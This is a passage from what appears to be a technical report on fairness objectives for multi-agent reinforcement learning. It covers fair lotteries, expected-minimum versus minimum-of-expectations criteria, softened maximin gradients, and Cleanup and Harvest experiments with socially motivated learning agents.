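Critics of fair lotteries also point out that the argument for tossing a coin seems to apply again after the toss. Once the coin has landed, one person is due to get the good and the other nothing, so a second toss would again raise the minimum expectation from 0 to 5. If the coin were tossed again every time for this reason, nobody would ever receive the good.

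Epstein and Segal answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that the planner's later choices should take this into account. In their example, a planner allocates one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money between two people. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second adds 1. The planner maximises the product of the two expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. A planner who considers only the present would then break the plan and give the loser both units of money, because this raises the product to 10 × 3 = 30.

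The planner no longer gains by breaking the plan if it also counts the branch that didn't happen. Over both branches, each person expects (12 + 2)/2 = 7 under the plan, for a product of 49. If the planner breaks the plan only in this branch, the winner's average is 6 and the loser's is 7.5, for a product of 45. An agent that values fair chances therefore has to remember the chances people had but didn't win, as well as their payoffs. A program that recalculates the minimum of expectations from scratch after each random event ignores those past chances.

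Harsanyi raised a different objection, asking why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" of birth. Epstein and Segal reply that their theory calls for a coin toss only between options that are equally good for society, and that earlier luck may already have made one option better. Their theory does not fix the date from which luck starts to count, so someone programming an agent would have to choose one.

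### Attempts to value both

Mixing the two measures is one way to value both. Any positive weight on the minimum of expectations makes a coin toss better than giving an indivisible good to one person. As long as that weight is below 0.8, the mixture still ranks 4 each above tossing for 10 and 0. Kota Saito gave a mixture of this kind an axiomatic basis in 2013, using Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 2012 that a preference for fair chances conflicts with the independence axiom, so the mixture cannot satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey objects that mixing combines the drawbacks of both measures. The mixture can rule out an option that everyone expects to gain from, and it can favor sacrificing resources for a lottery that improves no final distribution.

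Fleurbaey's own solution scores outcomes but respects expected payoffs when the risk creates no inequality. Many fairness functions don't respect expected payoffs even then. Suppose two agents can either receive 4 each or take a gamble that gives them 9 each or 0 each with equal probability. The gamble creates no inequality, and each agent expects 4.5 from it. But a planner who maximises the expected sum of the square roots of their payoffs would reject the gamble, because that sum averages 3 under the gamble and is 4 under the alternative.

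A designer can fix this by converting each outcome's score back into units of payoff before averaging, as the constant-elasticity form of α-fairness does. Fleurbaey calls the converted score the "equally distributed equivalent". In the example, the converted score is 9 or 0, which averages 4.5, so the planner accepts. Designers should use the converted scores when outcomes depend on chance, because converted and unconverted scores can rank gambles differently.

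The minimum needs no conversion because it is already in units of payoff. Fleurbaey proves that generalised Gini functions, such as Charness and Rabin's social term with δ below 1, also respect everyone's expected payoffs when averaged over outcomes, provided the agents' order from worst to best off is the same in every outcome.

The drawback is that one agent's gamble can no longer be judged separately from everyone else's payoffs. Suppose an agent with a certain payoff of 2 could instead toss a coin for 5 or 0, while a bystander has 2 either way. The agent's expected payoff rises to 2.5, but the expected minimum falls from 2 to 1. If the bystander has 10 instead, the expected minimum rises from 2 to 2.5. Fleurbaey worries that the welfare of the dead could influence decisions about the living in this way. In software, agents that have already finished their tasks could have the same effect.

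### Taking turns

In a game with many steps, a designer could also take the minimum at each step and add up the results. This penalises agents that take turns. Suppose two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma alternate, each exploiting the other every second round. In every round one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0, so the sum of the minimums stays at 0 however long they play. If both always defect, each gets 1 per round and the sum grows by 1 each round. Mutual defection therefore scores higher on this objective, even though after ten rounds it has given each agent only 10, compared with 25 from alternating.

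In some tasks the problem is worse, because agents or users can only be served in turn. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tests a simulated taxi that serves several routes but carries one passenger at a time. It earns a reward for a route when it drops off a passenger there. At most one route earns a reward at each step, so a minimum taken at each step would always be 0 and would give the taxi nothing to learn from. In this test, a fair policy alternated between routes.

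Taking the minimum of the agents' returns solves this problem. Discounting slightly disadvantages the agent that goes second, but this rarely matters. Suppose two agents can either take turns receiving 10 or each receive 4 at every step. Alternating forever gives the higher minimum return as long as the discount factor is above 2/3. Participants in Gates and colleagues' hotel experiment seem to have reasoned similarly when they served several drinks in a row.

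But the best action now depends on what each agent has already received. In their paper on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues give an example in which two users have so far received 10 and 0. The agent can now give them either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. The second choice has the higher future minimum, 5 against 0. But the first brings the totals to 10 and 10, and the second to 15 and 5, so the first is better when past rewards are included. If the users had started at 0 and 0, the second would be better.

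A policy that responds only to the current state of the environment cannot make this distinction. Fan and colleagues show how much this can lower the minimum. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out, and all the others receive 1. If it leaves out the user who was already rewarded, everyone ends with at least 1. Otherwise, the user left out ends with 0. An agent that remembers who was rewarded can always achieve a minimum of 1. An agent that sees only the current state can do no better than guess, so its expected minimum is 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users.

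The remedy is to add each agent's running total to the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this and rewards each action by how much it changes the welfare of the running totals. If two agents take turns receiving 10, the minimum of their totals after each of the first four steps is 0, 10, 10 and 20, so the rewards are 0, 10, 0 and 10. The rewards over an episode add up to the final minimum, so taking turns is not penalized.

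### When a random policy does better

Agents can take turns only if there are at least two goods. With one indivisible good worth 10, a deterministic policy must give it to one agent, so the other agent's expected payoff is 0, and so is the minimum of expectations. If a policy gives the good to the first agent with probability p and to the second otherwise, the minimum of expectations is the lower of 10p and 10(1 − p), which peaks at 5 when p is 1/2.

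This differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where some deterministic policy is always among the best. Randomising between two policies gives an average of their expected rewards, which can't exceed the higher of the two. The expected minimum is also an average, so an agent that remembers the running totals never needs to randomise to maximise it. With one good, the expected minimum is 0 for every p. The minimum of expectations isn't an average of this kind, so mixing two policies that each score 0 can produce 5. Siddique and colleagues make the same point about concave welfare functions in general, a class that includes the minimum, the Nash product and generalised Gini functions.

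The measures also rank ways of sharing a series of goods differently. Suppose there are two goods worth 10 each. Tossing a separate coin for each good gives both agents an expected 10, the same as taking turns, so the minimum of expectations is 10 under both methods. But half the time one agent wins both tosses and the other gets nothing, so the expected minimum is only 5 with coins, against 10 with turns. Only the expected minimum therefore gives a reason to prefer turn-taking where it is possible.

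### What a per-step reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that objectives that rank policies by several expected returns, here one for each agent, usually cannot be expressed as a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. If such a reward ranks every policy in the same order as the objective, then the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the returns. The minimum of the agents' expected returns therefore has no equivalent reward unless one agent has the lowest expected return under every policy, in which case the objective reduces to that agent's own reward.

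The single indivisible good shows why. A reward function would assign one number to giving the good to the first agent and another to giving it to the second. These numbers must be equal, because both choices have the same minimum of expectations. Tossing a coin would then have the same expected reward as either choice, but it should have more because its minimum of expectations is higher.

Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as a version of Harsanyi's for reinforcement learning. The agents' returns replace individual utilities, and the single reward replaces the planner's utility. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward follows expected utility. If it ranks policies only by the agents' expected returns, it is indifferent between two policies whenever every agent is. Anyone who wants both a maximin objective and an ordinary reward therefore faces the conflict that Diamond exposed.

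They also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, the return from one must equal the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no reward function adds up to the logarithm of an agent's return. Summing the logs of each step's reward gives a different quantity, which penalises uneven rewards over time.

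The theorem on several returns concerns the ranking of all policies, but a designer might care only about the best one. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. However, writing such a reward requires knowing the right policy in advance. Skalse and Abate also argue that the full ranking matters in practice, because training in complex environments usually doesn't reach the best policy.

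The theorem compares rewards defined on the same states, so changing the state is a more useful way around it. With running totals in the state, the expected minimum becomes an ordinary reward problem, as in Siddique and colleagues' construction. This doesn't work for the minimum of expectations, because in the single-good example there is no history to add and the coin toss should still score higher than either of the choices it mixes. An algorithm has to work directly on the agents' expected returns, and Skalse and Abate suggest a smoothed version of the minimum for this.

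### The dispute in reinforcement learning

Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have several rewards, such as speed and cost, and the same methods apply when each reward belongs to a different agent or user. Researchers in the field call a function that turns several returns into one number a scalarisation. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, distinguish two criteria:

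- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR)** apply the function to each episode's returns and then average the results. With the minimum, this is the expected minimum.
- **Scalarised expected returns (SER)** average the returns first and then apply the function. With the minimum, this is the minimum of expectations.

They illustrate the choice with commuters who can take a fast, expensive taxi or a slow, cheap train. Someone with a monthly travel budget who needs to be on time for at least 75% of trips should use SER, since only the averages matter. Someone who must never be late should use ESR, because arriving early on Tuesday does not make up for being late on Monday.

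In recent work, fairness researchers disagree about which criterion to use. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare (ESR) to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is unfair in every episode. In their example, one policy gives 1 to one of two users and 0 to the other, with each user equally likely to get the 1. Another policy always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. If the returns are averaged before computing welfare, the first policy has the higher Nash welfare, although in every episode one of the users gets nothing.

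Siddique, Li and colleagues reject this approach in the inference-time paper. They argue that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that the correct target is the welfare of expected returns. This argument is weak because, for any concave welfare function, expected welfare is a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns. A policy with a high score on expected welfare, Fan and colleagues' measure, therefore scores at least as high on the other. The reverse does not hold, since the coin toss scores 5 on the welfare of expected returns but 0 on expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues' method also conflicts with their argument, because its step-by-step rewards add up, on average, to expected welfare.

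Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, also maximise the welfare of expected returns and describe expected scalarised return as a lower bound on it. The bound is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two a designer should want. A stronger argument for averaging first is that it makes the problem easier to solve. Fan and colleagues prove that approximating the best expected Nash welfare beyond a certain accuracy is computationally intractable, while efficient methods exist for the Nash welfare of expected returns.

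The choice matters less when the same agents share many goods in an episode, because luck largely evens out. If a separate coin toss decides which of two agents gets each good, and each good is worth 10, then with one good the expected minimum is 0 and the minimum of expectations is 5. With two goods the figures are 5 and 10, and with a hundred they are about 460 and 500.

Episode length is usually chosen for technical convenience, but it determines which losses later gains can offset. Taking the minimum in each episode and then averaging penalises agents that take turns across episodes, just as taking it at each step penalises turn-taking within an episode. If the same two agents share a machine every day, their returns should be added up over weeks before the minimum is taken. If a service has new users each day, someone who gets 0 today doesn't benefit when someone else gets 10 tomorrow,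 so the minimum should be taken for each day before any averaging.

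## Training agents on these objectives, and whether learning is stable

A policy-gradient method improves an agent's objective in small steps, so training an agent on Charness–Rabin utility requires the gradient of that utility. Let Jᵢ be agent i's expected return, and let m be the agent whose expected return is currently lowest. If the designer averages returns before taking the minimum, the gradient for agent i is

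(1 − λ)∇Jᵢ + λδ∇Jₘ + λ(1 − δ)(∇J₁ + … + ∇Jₙ),

where ∇ covers only agent i's own parameters. The middle term therefore measures how agent i's behaviour affects the worst-off agent.

The algorithm makes the ordinary update, G · ∇ log p(a | s), but G is a weighted sum of all agents' returns, with the same weights that Charness–Rabin utility places on payoffs. During training, each agent's update therefore requires the rewards of all the others. Many algorithms also train a critic for each agent, a second network that estimates that agent's expected return.

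### A gradient that jumps

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q. Their expected payoffs are 1 − p + 4q − pq and 1 − q + 4p − pq, so whoever cooperates more is worse off. Suppose also that the agent is pure maximin (λ = δ = 1) and the co-player cooperates half the time. When p is below 0.5, the co-player has the lower payoff, and the gradient of the minimum payoff with respect to p is 3.5. When p is above 0.5, the agent has the lower payoff, and the gradient is −1.5. Because the gradient jumps between these values at p = 0.5, a learner with a fixed step size overshoots in both directions.

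The jump also creates points where learning can get stuck. When both agents cooperate half the time, each expects a payoff of 2.25. Neither can raise the minimum payoff alone, although together they could raise it to 3. The same is true whenever both cooperate at the same rate below 1, including zero.

An agent trained on the expected minimum avoids the jump because its objective, 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), is smooth in both probabilities. But the slope in p is 4q − 1, so two such agents learn to defect if both start out cooperating less than a quarter of the time.

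### Softening the minimum

A common remedy is to replace the minimum of expected returns with

−τ log(exp(−J₁/τ) + … + exp(−Jₙ/τ)),

where the temperature τ controls how soft it is. In the gradient, agent j then has a weight proportional to exp(−Jⱼ/τ). If two agents have returns of 4.0 and 4.1 and τ is 0.1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, instead of 1 and 0. If the first agent's return rises to 4.1 as well, the weights move gradually to 0.5 each.

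In the prisoner's dilemma, softening also removes the points where learning gets stuck. When both agents cooperate half the time, the slopes of their two returns get equal weight and average (3.5 − 1.5)/2 = 1, so each agent has a reason to cooperate more. When both cooperate at the same rate q, the average slope is 1.5 − q, which is always positive, so they move to full cooperation. But if the co-player keeps cooperating half the time, an agent with τ = 0.1 stops at a rate of about 0.517, because its own lower return has most of the weight there.

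Softening the minimum has drawbacks. The softened value is below the true minimum, by 0.03 in the example with 4.0 and 4.1 and by up to τ log n in general. The agent will also accept a small loss to the worst-off agent if the other gains more than 2.7 times as much. Finally, τ is in units of return, so multiplying all rewards by ten with τ fixed changes the weights from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.99995 and 0.00005, which brings the jump back.

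Large groups dilute the priority given to the worst-off agent. If one agent has a return of 4.0 and 99 others have 4.3, the worst-off agent gets only 17% of the weight at τ = 0.1. Lowering τ restores that agent's priority but makes the gradient change faster, so training needs smaller steps.

### Noisy estimates

Algorithms estimate each agent's return by averaging over sampled episodes. The lowest of these estimates tends to be below the true minimum, because it often belongs to an agent that was unlucky in those episodes. If the agents have equal true returns and independent, normally distributed errors, the estimated minimum is too low by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two agents, 1.35 for seven, and 2.5 for a hundred.

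This bias penalises equal returns, because it is largest when returns are close together. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2. The estimated minimum then averages 8.9 for a policy that gives two agents 10 each, and 9.0 for a policy that gives them 9 and 20. The second policy scores higher, although its true minimum is lower.

Noise also makes it hard to tell who is worst off. If two agents have true returns of 4.0 and 4.1, and the estimates have standard errors of 1, the algorithm picks the wrong agent 47% of the time. A designer can use one batch of episodes to identify the worst-off agent and a separate batch to measure its return. This removes the downward bias, but the algorithm can still pick the wrong agent. Using more episodes or a softer minimum reduces that problem.

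### Weak credit and idle agents

Total welfare avoids these problems but makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions achieve. Suppose there are seven agents whose returns are independent with equal variance, and an agent's action changes only its own return. The sum of the returns has seven times the variance of one return, so an agent trained on the sum needs seven times as many episodes to detect the effect as a self-interested agent. Partial concern for others makes learning easier than complete impartiality does, because the agent's own return has more weight. With λ = δ = 0.5 and a co-player worst off, the agent needs only twice as many episodes as a self-interested one.

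An agent trained on the sum of all agents' rewards may never learn to harvest. If two agents in Cleanup already collect every apple as it grows, a third that begins to harvest only takes apples the other two would have eaten. The total doesn't change, so the third agent's gradient is zero. A self-interested agent would gain from harvesting.

Giving weight to the minimum can help an agent that collects nothing, but the help may come too late. If five of seven agents collect nothing in an episode, the minimum stays at 0 even if one of them picks an apple. An objective based on the expected minimum gives them nothing to learn from until all five collect something in the same episode.

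### Co-players that learn at the same time

Even a well-estimated gradient can mislead an agent if its co-players are also changing. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that separate learners adapting simultaneously often drift into greedy behaviour and mutual defection unless the designer changes their rewards.

An entropy bonus can steady agents that learn separately. It rewards each agent for choosing more randomly, which prevents sudden switches between actions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove that with a large enough bonus, such agents converge at a geometric rate to a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The proof assumes that each agent can evaluate its policy exactly.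 Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus their proof needs is too large for this equilibrium to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

The bonus needed can also grow with the number of agents. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, proves that the equilibrium is unique and simultaneous updates converge when the bonus's weight exceeds NC/2, where N is the number of agents and C reflects how strongly their policies affect one another. If C stays the same, going from two agents to twenty raises this threshold tenfold.

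A unique equilibrium may be a bad one. For example, when two agents have λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.25, the agents converge to the same behaviour from any starting point, but each then cooperates only about 12% of the time. The randomness makes each agent an unreliable partner, which favours defection, the safer choice.

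### Seven agents in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues also trained agents in Cleanup on a version of the log utility from their threshold results above. Each agent maximises the log of its own expected return plus w times the logs of the others'. (The paper uses α for this weight, but in this report α is the fairness exponent.) The gradient divides each agent's contribution by that agent's expected return, so an agent that expects 2 apples counts five times as much as one that expects 10.

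Seven agents, each with its own neural networks, played episodes of 100 steps and saw only a small area around themselves. Xu and colleagues kept the episodes short so that agents starting near the apples would have an advantage. They first compared the sum of log returns with the plain sum of returns, giving every agent the same objective (w = 1).

| Shared objective | Apples per episode | Distribution |
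|---|---|---|
| Sum of log returns | About 120 | All seven agents collect similar amounts |
| Sum of returns | About 40 | Two agents harvest; the rest clean or do nothing |

The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent collects the same amount, was near 0.8 under the plain sum. With seven agents, it would be 0.71 if two split all the apples equally and 0.86 if one took them all, so one of the two harvesters probably took most of the apples.

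Agents trained to maximise the group's total gathered a third as many apples as agents trained on a different objective. This does not show that the sum is a worse goal for efficiency, because the policies that yielded 120 apples were available to both groups and the sum-trained agents failed to find them. Xu and colleagues similarly explain that each agent benefited from the others' rewards whatever it did, and the group got trapped in specialised roles. Dividing by expected returns reduced the influence of other agents' rewards and pushed agents harder to explore when the distribution became unequal.

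Xu and colleagues then varied w. The group with w = 0.7 collected the most apples, and the group with w = 1 collected the fewest and was the least equal. Performance also fell at w = 0.2, where agents had too little reason to clean. The Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. An intermediate w probably works best because agents still respond mainly to their own rewards, which they can influence most easily.

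These results come from an algorithm based on PPO, a method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Xu and colleagues inserted their weights into PPO without proving that its usual justification still holds. A simpler algorithm that follows their gradient formula directly was much noisier, with several steep drops during training, and did best at w = 0.5. They don't prove that either algorithm converges to any equilibrium. They also note that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity, so the experiment provides little evidence about sharing when there isn't enough for everyone.

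### A shared score that never falls

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives a proof for a different algorithm. All agents maximise the same α-fair function of their expected returns, which is the sum of the returns at α = 0 and the sum of their logs at α = 1. The designer adds a small constant ν to each return to keep it positive.

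The agents update one at a time in random order. Each accounts for the changes that earlier agents have just made and receives a penalty for moving far from its previous policy. An agent can always avoid the penalty by keeping that policy, so no update has to lower the shared score. The paper proves that the score never falls and that it converges, and that every combination of policies the process can settle on is a Nash equilibrium of the shared objective.

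The proof needs several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards are positive and bounded.
- Every policy gives every action at least some small probability.
- The algorithm knows exactly how each action affects each agent's expected return.
- All agents have the same objective, so none gives its own return extra weight. In Charness–Rabin terms, λ is 1.

The equilibrium may still be poor. In the stag hunt, both agents hunting hare remains an equilibrium under the shared objective, and the theorem does not rule out their staying there forever.

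The guaranteed steps are also tiny, because the penalty's multiplier is about 31 million for seven agents when α = 1, ν = 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and no action changes an agent's expected return by more than 1. The practical versions replace this penalty with a limit on how much each policy can change, and they estimate the effects of actions with neural networks, so the theorem does not cover them. The practical versions also assume that agents observe the full state, which agents in Cleanup normally don't.

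In Harvest, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the same methods trained on the sum, and distributed them more equally. In Cleanup, they again distributed apples more equally but collected barely more in total. The earlier PPO-based algorithm, which has no guarantee, seemed to do better in Cleanup than the new ones. This result and the small gap in total apples suggest that much of the threefold difference in the first experiment came from the algorithm used to train on the sum.

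Training became unstable when α rose above 1. At α = 1, a return of 1 has 10 times the weight of a return of 10, and at α = 1.5 it has 32 times the weight. At high α, the whole group's training therefore depends on its worst learner, and if that agent stops exploring, the others have little else to learn from. Smaller steps partly solve this, and in Cleanup, one of the two algorithms used a limit on step size that was ten times tighter for α = 1.5 than for lower values. Since α-fairness approaches maximin as α grows, training should be even less stable for an objective close to the pure minimum.

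### Earlier learners with social preferences

Research on learning agents with social preferences began with simpler changes to the reward. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer (2018) gave each agent a weighted sum of its own reward and its co-player's. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this makes agents more likely to reach the good equilibrium in stag hunts.

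In a stag hunt, raising λ reduces the number of starting points from which agents learn to hunt hare, although both hunting hare remains an equilibrium. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. A self-interested agent then does better by hunting stag only if its co-player hunts stag more than 75% of the time. With δ = 0, this threshold falls to 50% at λ = 0.5 and 37.5% at λ = 1. Two agents that start by hunting stag 60% of the time will therefore learn to hunt hare if they are self-interested and stag if λ is 0.5.

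In the same year, Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to games with many steps. In the version described in *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps a fading running total of everyone's rewards and loses utility in proportion to the gaps between its own total and the others'. The fading total gives agents credit for taking turns over short periods.

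This method has done poorly in later tests. Altmann and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, and the agents failed to cooperate with either the original payoffs or rescaled ones. The formula helps to explain why. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone cooperator gets 0 and falls 5 behind, so disliking being behind makes cooperation less attractive. Against a co-player that still chooses at random, cooperating is the better choice only if the dislike of being ahead exceeds the dislike of being behind by more than 0.6. The average human estimates given earlier don't meet this condition, because the dislike of being behind is the larger of the two.

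Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020) used social value orientation, a measure from psychology. The agent computes an angle from the ratio of the others' average reward to its own, and loses utility as the angle moves away from a target. A target of 45° means equal rewards. Unlike the original measure, this rule rewards the agent for keeping a particular ratio, so an agent that has fallen behind can restore the ratio by harming whoever is ahead.

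In Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu's fair-efficient networks (2019), rewards also depended on past outcomes. The follow-up on α-fair learning points out that such methods break an assumption of Markov games, because the same state and action can bring different rewards at different times. Including running totals in the state, as in the previous section, would solve this.

### Altruism and fairness combined

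Wei and colleagues looked at future returns instead of past rewards. For two agents, they use the utility

(a · own return^ρ + (1 − a) · other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as ρ goes to −∞ it approaches the minimum. It is the constant-elasticity function from the section on welfare functions, with an added weight a on the agent's own return. Like Charness–Rabin utility, it has separate parameters for concern for others and concern about inequality.

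Two agents trained in Cleanup with ten random seeds, for 50,000 episodes each. In the hard version of the game, attempts to clean failed half the time. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in an episode of 1,000 steps.

| Training signal | Runs where both clean | Runs where one cleans | Runs where neither cleans | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined utility (a = 0.3, ρ = 0.2) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
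| Average of both rewards | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Own reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.12 |

In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined utility and in three of ten with inequity aversion. Agents trained on the average reward settled into a division of labour that was easy to find but inefficient. As in the experiment with seven agents, they earned a lower average reward than agents trained on a fairer objective.

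Wei and colleagues also varied the two parameters. Putting more weight on the other agent's return led to more cleaning, until the weight became extreme and both rewards and work became very unequal. Lowering ρ, which increases concern about inequality, made rewards and work more equal but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Wei and colleagues chose a and ρ in a preliminary search. The chosen a of 0.3 means that each agent valued its partner's return more than its own, so a selfish partner would find it easy to exploit. The combined utility also earned the highest total reward per step in Harvest (0.72, against 0.58 for the average reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion), but each method had only one random seed. Fairness mattered less in Harvest because every method already gave the agents nearly equal rewards.

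### Agents with unequal rewards

Most of these experiments give every agent the same abilities and rewards, but Demir and colleagues tested what happens when these differ. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which an earlier conviction adds five years to one prisoner's sentence, whatever the outcome. If both cooperate, the prisoner without the conviction serves 1 year and the other serves 6. If only the prisoner with the conviction defects, they serve 3 and 5 years respectively.

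Defecting saves this prisoner one year and narrows the gap between the two prisoners' sentences from five years to two. If the prisoner is inequity-averse and counts each year of the gap as half a year of prison, defecting is worth 2.5 years, compared with 1 year for a selfish prisoner, so the preference that was supposed to support cooperation increases the incentive to defect.

Similar problems appeared in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. With social value orientation, they aimed at the high-reward agents with a beam that temporarily removes its target from the game.

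Demir and colleagues address this by rescaling each agent's running reward between its own lowest and highest values so far before comparing agents. They also give more social weight to agents with more influence over the others, and let nearby agents pass on estimates of how everyone is doing, so no agent needs constant access to all rewards. With these changes, agents in Harvest and in a two-player coin-collecting game cooperated more, and the low-reward agents stopped targeting the others.

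For a maximin objective, this rescaling can hide the agent that most needs help. An agent that has never had more than 2 counts as fully satisfied when it gets 2, even if the others get 20. Ignoring this low maximum may prevent pointless retaliation if it comes from the agent's role in the game, but if the others have always exploited the agent, the rescaling makes exploitation look normal.

### Mediators and max-min algorithms

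A designer can also leave the agents selfish and give the maximin objective to a central mediator. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) does this in games where one agent, the leader, moves first and the others respond. The mediator chooses the leader at each stage to raise the lowest expected return. Leading is profitable, so agents have a reason to act fairly so that they are chosen again.

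In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2. Over four rounds, two cooperative agents that alternate as leader get 6 each, whereas the follower of a fixed selfish leader gets −8. The promise of future leadership has no value in the last round, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end.

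Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that the agents converge to a fair equilibrium if everyone knows how the environment works, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has a single action that is best for being chosen to lead again. In tests with two and four agents, the method reached the best possible minimum in Chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. It requires a mediator that all agents obey and followers that respond only to immediate rewards.

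*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a more general result for a single learner with several rewards, such as a central controller that chooses every agent's actions. The method looks for the weights on the agents' returns that minimize the best achievable weighted sum. For each set of weights, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

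The right weights may not identify the right policy. With one indivisible good and two agents, equal weights make giving it to either agent equally good, so an algorithm that picks one recipient misses the fair policy, which is to toss a coin. Adding an entropy bonus breaks the tie in favour of randomising. It also makes the search for weights convex and smooth, so every local optimum is a global one. In the paper's example, the best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the algorithm chooses each with probability 0.498. With a weight of 1, the probability falls to 0.38, because the bonus also encourages a third, worse action.

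*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) keeps the agents separate and changes how they combine gradients. Each agent computes one gradient for its own return and one for the group's. When the two conflict, the agent takes the gradient of whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other. For example, if the agent's own return is lower and has gradient (1, −1), and the group's gradient is (0, 1), the agent moves along (1, 0), which helps the agent and leaves the group's return unchanged for a small step. The paper proves that this rule does not decrease either objective. It does not analyse which equilibrium the agents reach, a gap noted in the follow-up on α-fair learning.

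### What trains reliably, and at what scale

| Source | Objective | Who learns | Tested on | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Own log return plus w times the others' | Separate agents that share reward information | Cleanup, 7 agents | None |
| Xu and colleagues (follow-up) | Shared α-fair score | Agents that update in turn | Cleanup and Harvest | Score never falls, for the exact algorithm |
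| Wei and colleagues | Combined altruism and fairness | Separate agents that share reward information | Cleanup and Harvest, mostly 2 agents | None |
| Demir and colleagues | Rescaled inequity aversion or value orientation | Separate agents with local information | Coin game, 2 agents; Harvest, 10 agents | None |
| Dodwadmath and Maghsudi | Lowest return | A mediator and selfish agents | Matrix and collection games, 2 and 4 agents | Convergence with full information |
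| *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | Lowest return | One learner | Problems with several rewards | Convex and smooth with an entropy bonus |

For agents that learn separately, the best-supported objective is a smooth function that gives moderate priority to the worst off, such as the sum of log returns. Agents seem to learn faster when they also give some extra weight to their own returns, though the evidence for this is mainly one experiment in Cleanup. Agents trained on the plain sum of returns, the easiest objective to write down, repeatedly settled into inefficient roles, though better algorithms seem to fix much of this.

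The hard minimum has good guarantees only when a central learner or mediator controls enough of the game. Separate agents can train on a softened minimum instead, but the instability at α = 1.5 suggests that it shouldn't be too sharp. None of these experiments trained agents on Charness–Rabin utility with δ between 0 and 1. The closest is Willis and colleagues' reward sharing, which corresponds to δ = 0 and worked with seven agents.

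Nearly all the tests with separate learners used small grid worlds, and the largest group reported had ten agents. The agents also trained together from the start, all with the same kind of objective. An agent trained this way has had no practice with partners that have a different kind of objective.

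## Uncertainty about what the other agents will do

An agent that meets a stranger has to act on a guess about how the stranger will behave. Let p be the probability the agent gives to its co-player cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By the thresholds for known behaviour, cooperating instead of defecting changes the agent's utility by 3λ + 2λδ − 2 if the co-player cooperates and by 4λ(1 − δ) − 1 if the co-player defects. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

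p(3λ + 2λδ − 2) + (1 − p)(4λ(1 − δ) − 1) ≥ 0.

Take an agent with λ = 0.9. If δ = 0, the two changes are +0.7 and +2.6, so it cooperates whatever it believes. If δ = 1, they are +2.5 and −1, so it cooperates only when p is at least 1/3.5, or about 0.29. (The order of averaging makes no difference here, because a cooperator is never ahead and a defector is never behind.)

The same condition gives the smallest λ at which an agent with a given belief cooperates:

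| Belief p | δ = 0 (total welfare) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
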